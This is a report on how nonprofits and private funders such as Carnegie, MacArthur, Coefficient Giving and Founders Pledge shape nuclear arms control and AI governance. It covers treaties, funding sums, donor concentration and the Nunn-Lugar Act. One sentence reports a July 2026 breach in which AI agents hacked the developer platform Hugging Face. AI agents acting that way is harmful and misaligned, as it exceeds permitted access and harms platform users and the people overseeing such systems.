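# Nonprofits and Private Funders in the International Governance of Nuclear and AI Technology

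## The rules for nuclear and AI technology, and the private bodies that try to shape them

International governance means the treaties, institutions, standards and shared expectations by which states and other actors manage a technology across borders. Governments do most of this work. They sign the treaties, pay the inspectors and, when they choose to, punish those who break the rules. Private bodies have tried to influence the rules for nuclear technology since the 1940s, when scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb began to lobby for its control. They have tried to influence the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) mainly since the 2010s. Many of these bodies are nonprofits, organisations that may not distribute profits to owners. Others are wealthy individuals and the advisers who help them give money away. They pay for university posts, host unofficial talks between rival states,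 campaign for treaties, and check whether governments and companies do what they promised.

The rules that nonprofits and private funders try to shape are very different for the two technologies. Nuclear weapons come under a treaty more than half a century old, with a permanent inspectorate, although much of the framework around that treaty has recently disappeared. AI has declarations, advisory panels and voluntary promises, most of them from the last three years.

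### Nuclear treaties and inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 member states. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the five states that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons, never joined.

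The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks the first half of that bargain. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how its inspectors visit nuclear facilities and report to a board of 35 states. If the board concludes that a country is breaking its obligations, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Inspectors are not always the first to find a violation. An opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the agency's inspections followed. Sanctions and a decade of diplomacy led to a 2015 deal that limited the programme, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

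The United States and Russia limited their own arsenals through separate two-country treaties. The last was New START, which took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The two governments exchanged data and inspected each other's bases, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to respect its limits for one more year, but President Trump declined and said he wanted a new and better treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The United States had already withdrawn from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and from the Open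 Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. Russia left Open Skies in 2021.

No negotiations have replaced any of this. Washington wants China in the next agreement, but China refuses three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an Arms Control Today editorial by the director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit, points out that the same three countries went further in a 2022 statement with France and Britain, which named a world without nuclear weapons as the goal.

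The NPT's members hold a review conference every five years. The latest, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks without an agreed text, as had the conferences of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace much of the breakdown to a single line of the draft, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the line, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian facilities under inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward for adoption.

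Agreement would have achieved little. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The UN's meeting record, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists some of what was cut between the first and last versions: no first use, a successor to New START, and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded members that their legal duties under the treaty continue regardless. The next review conference is in 2031.

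### Declarations and panels for AI

No treaty limits what developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) may build, and no international agency can inspect them. Some binding law exists, including the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights that opened for signature in 2024, but neither created an agency like the IAEA.

Governments have mostly held meetings about AI. At the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, more than twenty countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI carries risks from deliberate misuse and from systems that do not behave as their makers intended. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, companies made voluntary safety commitments. Summits in Paris and New Delhi followed. Several governments also founded institutes to test AI models, and these institutes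 now compare methods through an international network.

The UN has added two bodies of its own, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the panel is meant to give all countries the same evidence and the dialogue is meant to give each of them a voice, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither evidence nor a hearing is a rule, though both are useful before a negotiation.

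According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries called on 21 September 2026 for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not join them. The same month, President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

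The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, convened by President Macron, followed on 9 November. Its signers promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, keep a public store of non-sensitive test results, warn one another about serious incidents, and provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

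Published versions of the declaration list different signers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, including LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's research nonprofit. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch version, lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies and no civil-society bodies. It also adds verification, or checking whether parties keep their commitments, to the matters on which the signers want quick results, a word that does not appear in the Canadian text.

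Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to the AFP report in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's closing document urged foundations, governments, companies and financial institutions to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants wanted philanthropies to help provide shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

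### Who the private actors are

The same types of private body turn up in both fields, although the match is closer for some than for others.

| Type | What it does | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Makes grants, usually from one fortune | Carnegie Corporation of New York, which the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie endowed | Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz |
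| Donor adviser | Researches problems and recommends grants to donors | Longview Philanthropy, through its fund for nuclear weapons policy | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures |
| Think tank | Publishes analysis and briefs officials | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in California | Centre for the Governance of AI, in Britain |
| Campaign | Presses governments in public for a particular rule | International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which sought the 2017 treaty banning them | Pause AI, which wants a halt to training the most powerful models |
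| Evaluator | Checks from outside what a state or company is doing | Institute for Science and International Security, which studies satellite pictures of suspected nuclear sites | METR, which tests what frontier models can do |
| Company-linked foundation | Draws its wealth from one company, or controls it | Ford Foundation, whose endowment began as shares in the Ford Motor Company | OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's business |

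One organisation often does several of these kinds of work. The Arms Control Association, for example, publishes a journal of record for its field and also lobbies. Its *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026) surveys protests at the end of New START. It counts 50 organisations behind a call for new talks, and more than 70,000 letters that about 16,000 people sent to Congress in answer to a joint appeal by 16 groups. These figures show how much effort went into the campaigning, but the treaty still lapsed.

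The Future of Life Institute, which works on AI, is just as hard to classify. It makes grants, and it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the campaign groups ControlAI and Pause AI, an actors' union and several religious bodies. It also hosts policy papers on its website, including Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes roughly the institutions named in its title. Other campaigners have focused on setting a deadline rather than designing institutions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), launched during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any such limits, and the framework Guterres wants is up to a year away.

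The last row of the table is the weakest match. The OpenAI Foundation controls one of the companies that any international rules for AI would have to bind, whereas Ford made cars, and the Ford Foundation had sold its last Ford shares by the mid-1970s.

### Where the comparison breaks down

That mismatch is part of a wider difference in what donors own. Donors who funded work on nuclear weapons rarely owned any of the industry that made them, but many donors to AI work hold shares in AI companies, so the rules their grantees propose could change the value of those shares.

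States built nuclear weapons, and although contractors did much of the work, the government owned the product and decided who could know about it. Companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public, which is why chief executives are among the signers of the Paris Call, while only states are parties to the NPT. Companies have also begun to propose the institutions that would oversee them. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation able to slow the development of frontier models if necessary, a week after its rival Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Nonprofits that wanted to change nuclear policy had to persuade governments, but those that want to change AI policy also have to deal with the companies, and may need their permission to test anything.

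Nuclear inspectors can track material by weight. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as the quantity from which someone might make a bomb, and a plant that cannot account for that much has to explain the discrepancy. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that a thief can copy without removing the original, so an inventory check would not detect the theft. Inspectors would also learn little from examining the file. *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, notes that developers themselves struggle to predict what goes on in their models.

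Advisers to the UN therefore suggest measuring computing power instead. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies it as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier models need it and because inspectors could track the chips or manufacturers could build controls into them. Computing power is AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, but not a close one. Chips give off no radiation for detectors to find, and controlling the hardware used for training comes too late once someone has released the finished model.

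Researchers have argued about such limits for a decade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI, and sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on safety regulation are the most hopeful. They suggest that AI regulators could borrow from nuclear power the principle that an operator must show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold.

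The writers on international institutions are much less confident. An "IAEA for AI" is among the models they most often propose and criticise. Critics cite the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the speed at which AI changes, the role of private companies, and the lack of any event that has changed opinion about AI as Hiroshima changed opinion about the bomb. Many of these writers would rather combine parts of several institutions than copy one.

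The historical studies often discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. One work in the review contrasts this with the NPT, which it argues became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, good institutional design is not enough, and a serious AI agreement has to wait until the United States and China see restraint as in their own interest.

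Hatz's main conclusion is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as mutual assured destruction, which has inspired a proposal that rival states deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, and makes radical proposals respectable, because serious people once made equally radical ones to Churchill and Roosevelt.

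This is persuasive to a point, but the selection of works favours it. Hatz included only studies that draw on the nuclear case to advise on AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. Someone who thinks the comparison is hopeless is unlikely to write a study that draws advice from it. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but much weaker evidence that the resulting advice is sound. Some of these researchers concede this, since there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with different policies.

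Nonprofits and donors come up only indirectly in the four groups. Where inspection looks impossible, several authors fall back on other things that helped in nuclear arms control, including shared norms, openness between rivals, and communities of experts.

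## Goals, sums and the case for private money

Governments pay for some of the work of building norms and expert communities and maintaining contact between rivals, and a small group of donors pays for much of the rest. These donors disagree about what they are trying to achieve, and in nuclear policy some of them could reasonably think that others are doing harm.

### What the funders want

The Ploughshares Fund, an American grantmaker, wants to eliminate nuclear weapons and stop more states from getting them, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. In 2015, the MacArthur Foundation of Chicago chose the narrower goal of ending the production and stockpiling of the material that fuels the weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York has a broader aim, to prevent both the spread and the use of nuclear weapons, according to its *$8.2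 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn created in 2001, has concentrated on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. More recently, it has worked to keep the growth of nuclear power from increasing the risk of proliferation, according to NTI (2026).

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has a different goal: to minimise the damage from nuclear war. Its 2023 guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, starts from how deaths grow with the size of a war. Founders Pledge cites an estimate that a hundred-bomb war between India and Pakistan would kill 27 million people directly and starve more than 250 million, as smoke blocked the sun and crops failed. Multiplying the Hiroshima bomb's death toll of 70,000 to 140,000 by a hundred gives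 only 7 to 14 million. Founders Pledge admits that the climate science is weak, but points out that half the estimate would still mean more than 100 million people starving.

Founders Pledge therefore favours work "to the right of boom", which means finding ways to stop a nuclear war from growing after someone has used the first weapon. Its *Philanthropy to the right of boom* found, from a search of grant records, that at most one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy went to such work. Funders who consider the weapons immoral in themselves have little reason to support it, and some critics fear that preparing to limit a nuclear war makes war look winnable. Founders Pledge in turn doubts that disarmament is always safe, since a state with few warheads may aim them at cities.

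Funders of AI work differ in other ways. Coefficient Giving, the largest, concentrates on catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, gives mostly to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest by the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists data-centre certification, speed limits and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. The Astralis Foundation funds cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China, and expertise on AI governance in Europe.

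The OpenAI Foundation puts more emphasis on spreading AI's benefits, and its programmes include curing diseases as well as what it calls AI resilience. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds some safety research, but an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes its wider AI portfolio as focused more on beneficial uses and on accelerating AI's capabilities. A list of safety funders can therefore include both donors who want to limit the speed of AI development and donors who want to increase it.

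Foundations with a background in civil rights and social policy have paid more attention to harms that AI already causes. Ten of them, including the Ford Foundation, MacArthur and the Open Society Foundations, announced more than $200 million for AI work in November 2023. They wanted to protect democracy and rights, strengthen workers' position and support international rules.

### The argument for private money

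Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, made the case for private money in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). His organisation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that began in 2007, and Good Ventures, which Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient Giving took its present name in November 2025. It has given away about $7 billion, most of it from the couple's fortune, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it funds, along with global health and farm animal welfare.

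Berger thinks philanthropy should pay for public goods "before the government is ready to regulate". He also thinks it should be willing to look strange and to support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack both a market and the support of most voters. Berger is defending his own employer, but his case rests on four claims that anyone can examine, and each faces a serious objection.

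One claim is that markets supply too little safety from catastrophe because it is a global public good. Nobody can keep others from enjoying a public good, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose a project costs $10 million and lowers the risk of catastrophe by an amount worth one cent to each of the world's 8 billion people. The total benefit is $80 million, so the project is well worth doing. But no individual would pay $10 million for one cent's worth of safety, and a company that carried out the project could not charge for it, because people would be equally safe whether or not they paid. AI companies do hire safety researchers, but they have little commercial reason to pay for research showing that they should withhold a product. Berger remarks that one would not necessarily want these companies to regulate themselves.

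Donors cannot buy safety directly, so they fund research, meetings and campaigns that they hope will produce it. Founders Pledge concedes that, for many nuclear measures, experts do not even know whether the effect is good or bad. If a campaign made war more likely, the danger, like safety, would affect everyone. The arithmetic explains why a good project might go unfunded, but it does not show that any particular project is good.

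Governments can tax people to pay for public goods, so the case for private money also depends on the claim that governments underprovide this one. They might do so because each country receives only part of the benefit. In the same example, a country with 4 per cent of the world's population would receive $3.2 million of the $80 million benefit, so it would not pay $10 million for it. People not yet born also have no vote in any country. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, argues that governments pursue narrow security interests that can conflict with those of humanity as a whole, and that someone has to check them. Toma was then the director of the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors. Berger says governments have founded AI safety institutes but have struggled to keep their staff.

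Yet governments already spend far more than donors on managing these dangers. *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an early review of the field by Berger's organisation, Coefficient Giving, acknowledged this about the United States, other governments and the IAEA. Many officials would also count spending on the arsenals themselves, because they believe that deterrence prevents war. A country targeted by other states' missiles also has more to lose than its share of the world's population suggests. The claim is most convincing for work that governments have a motive to avoid, such as criticism of their own war plans. Toma's argument for a check on governments would apply to such work however much governments spent.

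Donors are also supposed to act earlier and more independently than governments. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, when Berger was sceptical of the work and the release of ChatGPT was seven years away. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he gives the example of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient gave $250,000 to MATS's forerunner in 2019, when it was a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Redwood Research, which Coefficient also helped to start, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the July 2026 breach in which AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face.

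These are good examples of funders acting early, but Berger chose them because they succeeded, and a fair test would include early bets that failed. It is harder to show that private funders are independent of government. Founders Pledge suggests that funders and think tanks may follow the government's lead, because they attend the same events as officials and people move between government and private jobs. Berger sees some of this movement as an advantage, since regulators could later hire experts whose training donors funded. If so, the career moves that give donors influence over governments also make it harder for donors to stay independent of them.

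The last claim is that small sums can have large effects. A grant that changes how a government behaves can redirect far more money than the grant itself, so Founders Pledge recommends funding policy advocacy. The size of the possible disaster also matters. Berger recalls that his colleagues took up AI because a low probability of a very large outcome justified the attention. Founders Pledge similarly calculates that if a nuclear terrorist attack would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war 1 billion, preventing the war is 10,000 times as effective, all else equal.

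Founders Pledge itself notes that all else is not equal. The calculation assumes that a dollar lowers the probability of both events by the same amount, and nobody knows whether it does. One estimate that Founders Pledge cites puts the chance of nuclear war at around 1 per cent a year, with bounds of 0.1 and 10 per cent. The effect of a grant adds further uncertainty to that hundredfold range. Even in hindsight, the effect of private funding is hard to establish. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes Mitchel Wallerstein, who reported in 2001, when he was a vice president of MacArthur, that many analysts doubted private support had much to do with the end of the Cold War. Leverage also multiplies the harm from mistakes, since a small grant can persuade a government to adopt a bad policy.

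### How much money there is

Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work between 2014 and 2020, according to Founders Pledge, which cites Toma's figure from the Peace and Security Funders Group's database. The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their weapons in 2025, according to *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* by ICAN, which campaigns for a nuclear ban. That was 19 per cent more than in the previous year, and the United States accounted for over half of the total. The states' spending in 2025 was about 2,500 times the donors' annual giving.

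The two figures come from different years, and the database may miss grants made outside the United States, but neither problem could explain a gap of that size. More importantly, the ratio compares unlike things. Missile submarines cost more than seminars regardless of how well either works, so the ratio does not prove that donors give too little. It does show that donors cannot match government spending and have to change what governments do instead.

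Estimates of annual nuclear philanthropy after 2020 differ. Founders Pledge subtracted MacArthur's contribution and arrived at about $30 million, which would make the ratio almost 4,000 to 1. Toma expected about $42 million because Longview Philanthropy planned to add around $10 million a year.

AI philanthropy is already much larger. The figures below are Manifund's estimates, as of 1 November 2026, of what each funder gives to AI safety.

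| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | About $32 million | About $138 million |
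| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

Some of this money is counted twice because funders sometimes give through one another. Coefficient's billion dollars is its budget for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. Even so, the 2025 total is roughly twelve times the annual figure for nuclear work.

Manifund's totals do not separate governance from technical research on making AI systems themselves safe. Coefficient's figures do not give a reliable total for governance either. Coefficient reports that its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and its public database lists $324 million in 2025 for its main AI fund. Subtracting the technical safety grants from the fund's total would leave $167 million for everything else, including governance, but the database is incomplete. Coefficient later said that it had committed $351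 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building (paying for people, training and institutions), which is more than the database lists for the entire fund.

The evidence on governance money is otherwise patchy. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces the field's research directions, dates the field's rapid growth to the period after ChatGPT. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered policy, law and international coordination, and typically offered grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, names governance as its only AI programme on its website, but its $100 million may also have to cover animal welfare and other causes. Astralis concentrates on governance and international cooperation more than the other large funders do. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. If it reaches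 its target of about $100 million, it alone will have moved twice as much in a year as all nuclear donors together typically did before 2021.

### Depending on a few donors

In 1984, 75 foundations made grants in international security, which includes nuclear policy. The number fell to 55 by 1988 and to 25 by 1994, according to Wallerstein's figures, which Persbo and Seyle repeat. The end of the Cold War explains only part of the decline, since 20 of the 50 foundations that left did so before the Berlin Wall fell. Persbo and Seyle add that some funders thought arms control had stalled, while others began funding work on terrorism and civil wars instead. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the following decade. Many nonprofits then sought government grants, until those shrank too. A nonprofit that relies on government grants is also poorly placed to provide the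 check on governments that Toma wants.

By 2020 MacArthur was supplying about $15 million of the field's $47 million a year, or 32 per cent. Its share may have been about two-fifths, because Inside Philanthropy puts its grants at around $20 million a year from 2015. The nuclear programme was one of MacArthur's "big bets", programmes with a time limit and an ambitious goal. The foundation decided to leave the field when an evaluation found no way to reach the goal in time, although nuclear weapons had not become less dangerous. It announced the decision in 2021.

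MacArthur set aside $30 million for final grants running until 2023. The first $21.3 million went to 28 organisations. Of this, $9.2 million kept existing dialogues going through bodies such as the Stimson Center and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Other grants paid for efforts to bring new people into the field, question the theory of nuclear deterrence, and study the links between nuclear and climate risks.

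Losing a third of the money would not affect all organisations equally. Toma mapped the grants made from 2014 to 2020 and found that some MacArthur grantees had few other major funders. An organisation that drew most of its income from MacArthur might have to close. One that had never received a MacArthur grant would lose nothing at first but soon face more competition for the remaining donors. Large, multi-year grants had also allowed organisations to take risks and attract talent, which is difficult with small, restricted grants. Toma predicted a "potentially irreversible" brain drain as experts who lost their posts moved to other fields.

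The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was briefly a possible replacement. According to Founders Pledge, the fund had made one of its largest grants partly to support nuclear grantmaking. FTX went bankrupt in late 2022, and grantees risked having the bankruptcy court take money back.

Carnegie, by then the largest private funder of nuclear work, tried to attract new donors by pooling money. In April 2025 it launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Founders Pledge, Longview, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) puts the launch funding at up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. Carnegie circulates the proposals it receives, and each member decides for itself which to support. Matching funds are available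 for some proposals. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* explains that the members pool money because the most promising projects usually need more than one funder can provide.

The first call drew nearly 500 applications. In January 2026 the members chose 12 of them and awarded $5.44 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the winners. The Atlantic Council received the most, $680,000, for work on deterrence and managing escalation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether anyone could verify the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre received $473,500 to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme from open sources.

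Pooling has not ended the dependence on Carnegie. Carnegie Corporation of New York paid about $3 million of the $5.44 million, or 55 per cent, according to the grants it published the same day. It was the only backer of one of the 12 projects, and it made another 12 grants outside the consortium, worth about $5.2 million. The two announcements total less than $11 million, whereas MacArthur alone used to give about $15 million a year, but the consortium planned a second call for the spring. Most of its members were already funding nuclear work. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that joined in January, widens the funding base slightly.

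AI safety depends even more heavily on one source. Coefficient's $409 million was about 72 per cent of the 2025 total in Manifund's list, more than twice MacArthur's share of nuclear funding. Good Ventures supplied around four-fifths of what Coefficient gave that year. Moskovitz also funded $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, so a group with grants from both Coefficient and SFF may have fewer independent backers than it appears.

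Coefficient's share is forecast to fall to just over half in 2026, mainly because the OpenAI Foundation is starting to give and Longview is giving more. Donations from employees who grow rich from AI company shares may reduce it further. Astralis already has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

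## Paying for a community of experts

Donors in both fields spend heavily on doctoral fellowships, research posts, meetings and training. They want experts to be available when a government decides it needs advice, which may be years later or never. The groups they hope to create are what political scientists call epistemic communities, and researchers have studied when such groups influence international rules.

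### Experts who share values and evidence

In the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, which give them a reason to act, and beliefs about what causes a problem, which suggest how to solve it. They also agree on how to judge whether a claim is true, and they work on the same policy problems because they think this will make people better off.

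Haas expected such experts to matter most when leaders are uncertain, especially after a shock. Leaders who do not understand a problem cannot easily work out their country's interests, so they turn to people who can explain the problem's causes and the likely results of each policy. Some of the experts then take government posts, and their ideas outlast the emergency. Leaders may also consult experts to get support for a decision they have already made, or to have somebody to blame if it goes wrong.

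In the same issue, Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied the idea to nuclear arms control. Leaders had never experienced a nuclear war between two armed rivals, so they relied on theories and models of how one might start and how to control it. Adler argued that an American epistemic community developed these theories and played a key role in making arms control an accepted international practice. Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* dates the theory to the start of the Kennedy administration and gives academics most of the credit.

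Haas distinguished epistemic communities from other groups by whether their members share values and whether they share an understanding of causes.

| Group | Shared values on the issue | Shared understanding of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No |
| Profession or academic discipline | No | Yes |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No |

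The difference between an epistemic community and an interest group appears when the evidence changes. Haas gives the example of whaling, where whale biologists, industry managers and environmental campaigners all tried to influence the rules. If new findings had undermined the biologists' beliefs about whales, Haas would have expected them to withdraw from the debate, and the managers and campaigners to carry on. Few experts are likely to find it easy to withdraw. Haas observes that members of epistemic communities support one another in views that may be unpopular elsewhere, which discourages them from recanting.

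A think tank is an organisation with a budget and staff, whereas an epistemic community is a network whose members may work at several think tanks, in universities and in government. A donor can found a think tank by funding it. An epistemic community also requires its members to come to agree, which a donor can encourage by paying for posts and meetings but cannot guarantee.

Real groups don't fit neatly into these categories. Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center and had grants from MacArthur and Carnegie, puts academics, grassroots activists and policy analysts on "the same team", although Haas would call the activists an interest group. Cross (2013) argues in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the influence of expert communities varies and depends partly on how they work internally. Cross also complains that most of the research consists of single case studies,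 which makes it hard to know how often these communities fail.

### The Nunn-Lugar Act

One of those case studies concerns a law that foundations often count among their successes. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the United States Congress agreed to spend defence money on securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. The law is commonly called the Nunn-Lugar Act, after the Democratic senator Sam Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar.

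The foundations had started work almost ten years earlier. David Hamburg, a professor of psychiatry, became president of Carnegie Corporation of New York in 1982 and hired Jane Wales, a specialist in arms control. According to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on Hamburg's oral history, they paid for working groups of American and Soviet scholars, one of which met twice a year, and introduced scholars to members of Congress from both parties. Hamburg, Nunn and Lugar also sat on a small committee on weapons proliferation with William Perry of Stanford University and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

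MacArthur concentrated on bringing in new people. *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, by Benedict, Platz and Schlater, says that many young Americans had avoided international security after the Vietnam War. Benedict, who ran the programme from 1991 to 2005, recalls a field stuck in a "singular mindset" about deterrence. MacArthur therefore funded fellowships at major universities and supported journalists, activists and scholars elsewhere. Jerry Wiesner, a board member, hoped the younger recipients would ask their elders "rude questions".

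MacArthur was also an early funder of Harvard's centre for international security, in 1984. In 1989 it gave Brookings $5 million over five years. With this money and Carnegie's, Steinbruner, Perry and the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter developed the idea of cooperative security. They proposed that the two superpowers should make each other safer by jointly securing and reducing their weapons instead of relying on threats.

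In August 1991, hardliners briefly seized power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn was in Moscow that month and came home worried about who controlled the nuclear arsenal. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), published by Coefficient Giving, collects accounts from participants and scholars of what happened next.

Nunn and Les Aspin, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have provided help with storing and dismantling weapons, but also humanitarian aid and housing for retired Soviet missile officers. The White House gave it little support, and polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment on 13 November.

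By then Carter's team at Harvard had finished *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Carnegie-funded study of how control over Soviet nuclear weapons could fail as the country broke up. On 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented the study, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to start drafting a new bill. Two days later, he repeated the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators. Nunn and Lugar now described the plan as an investment in America's own security. The Senate passed the bill, which provided $400 million, by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and President Bush signed it on 12 December.

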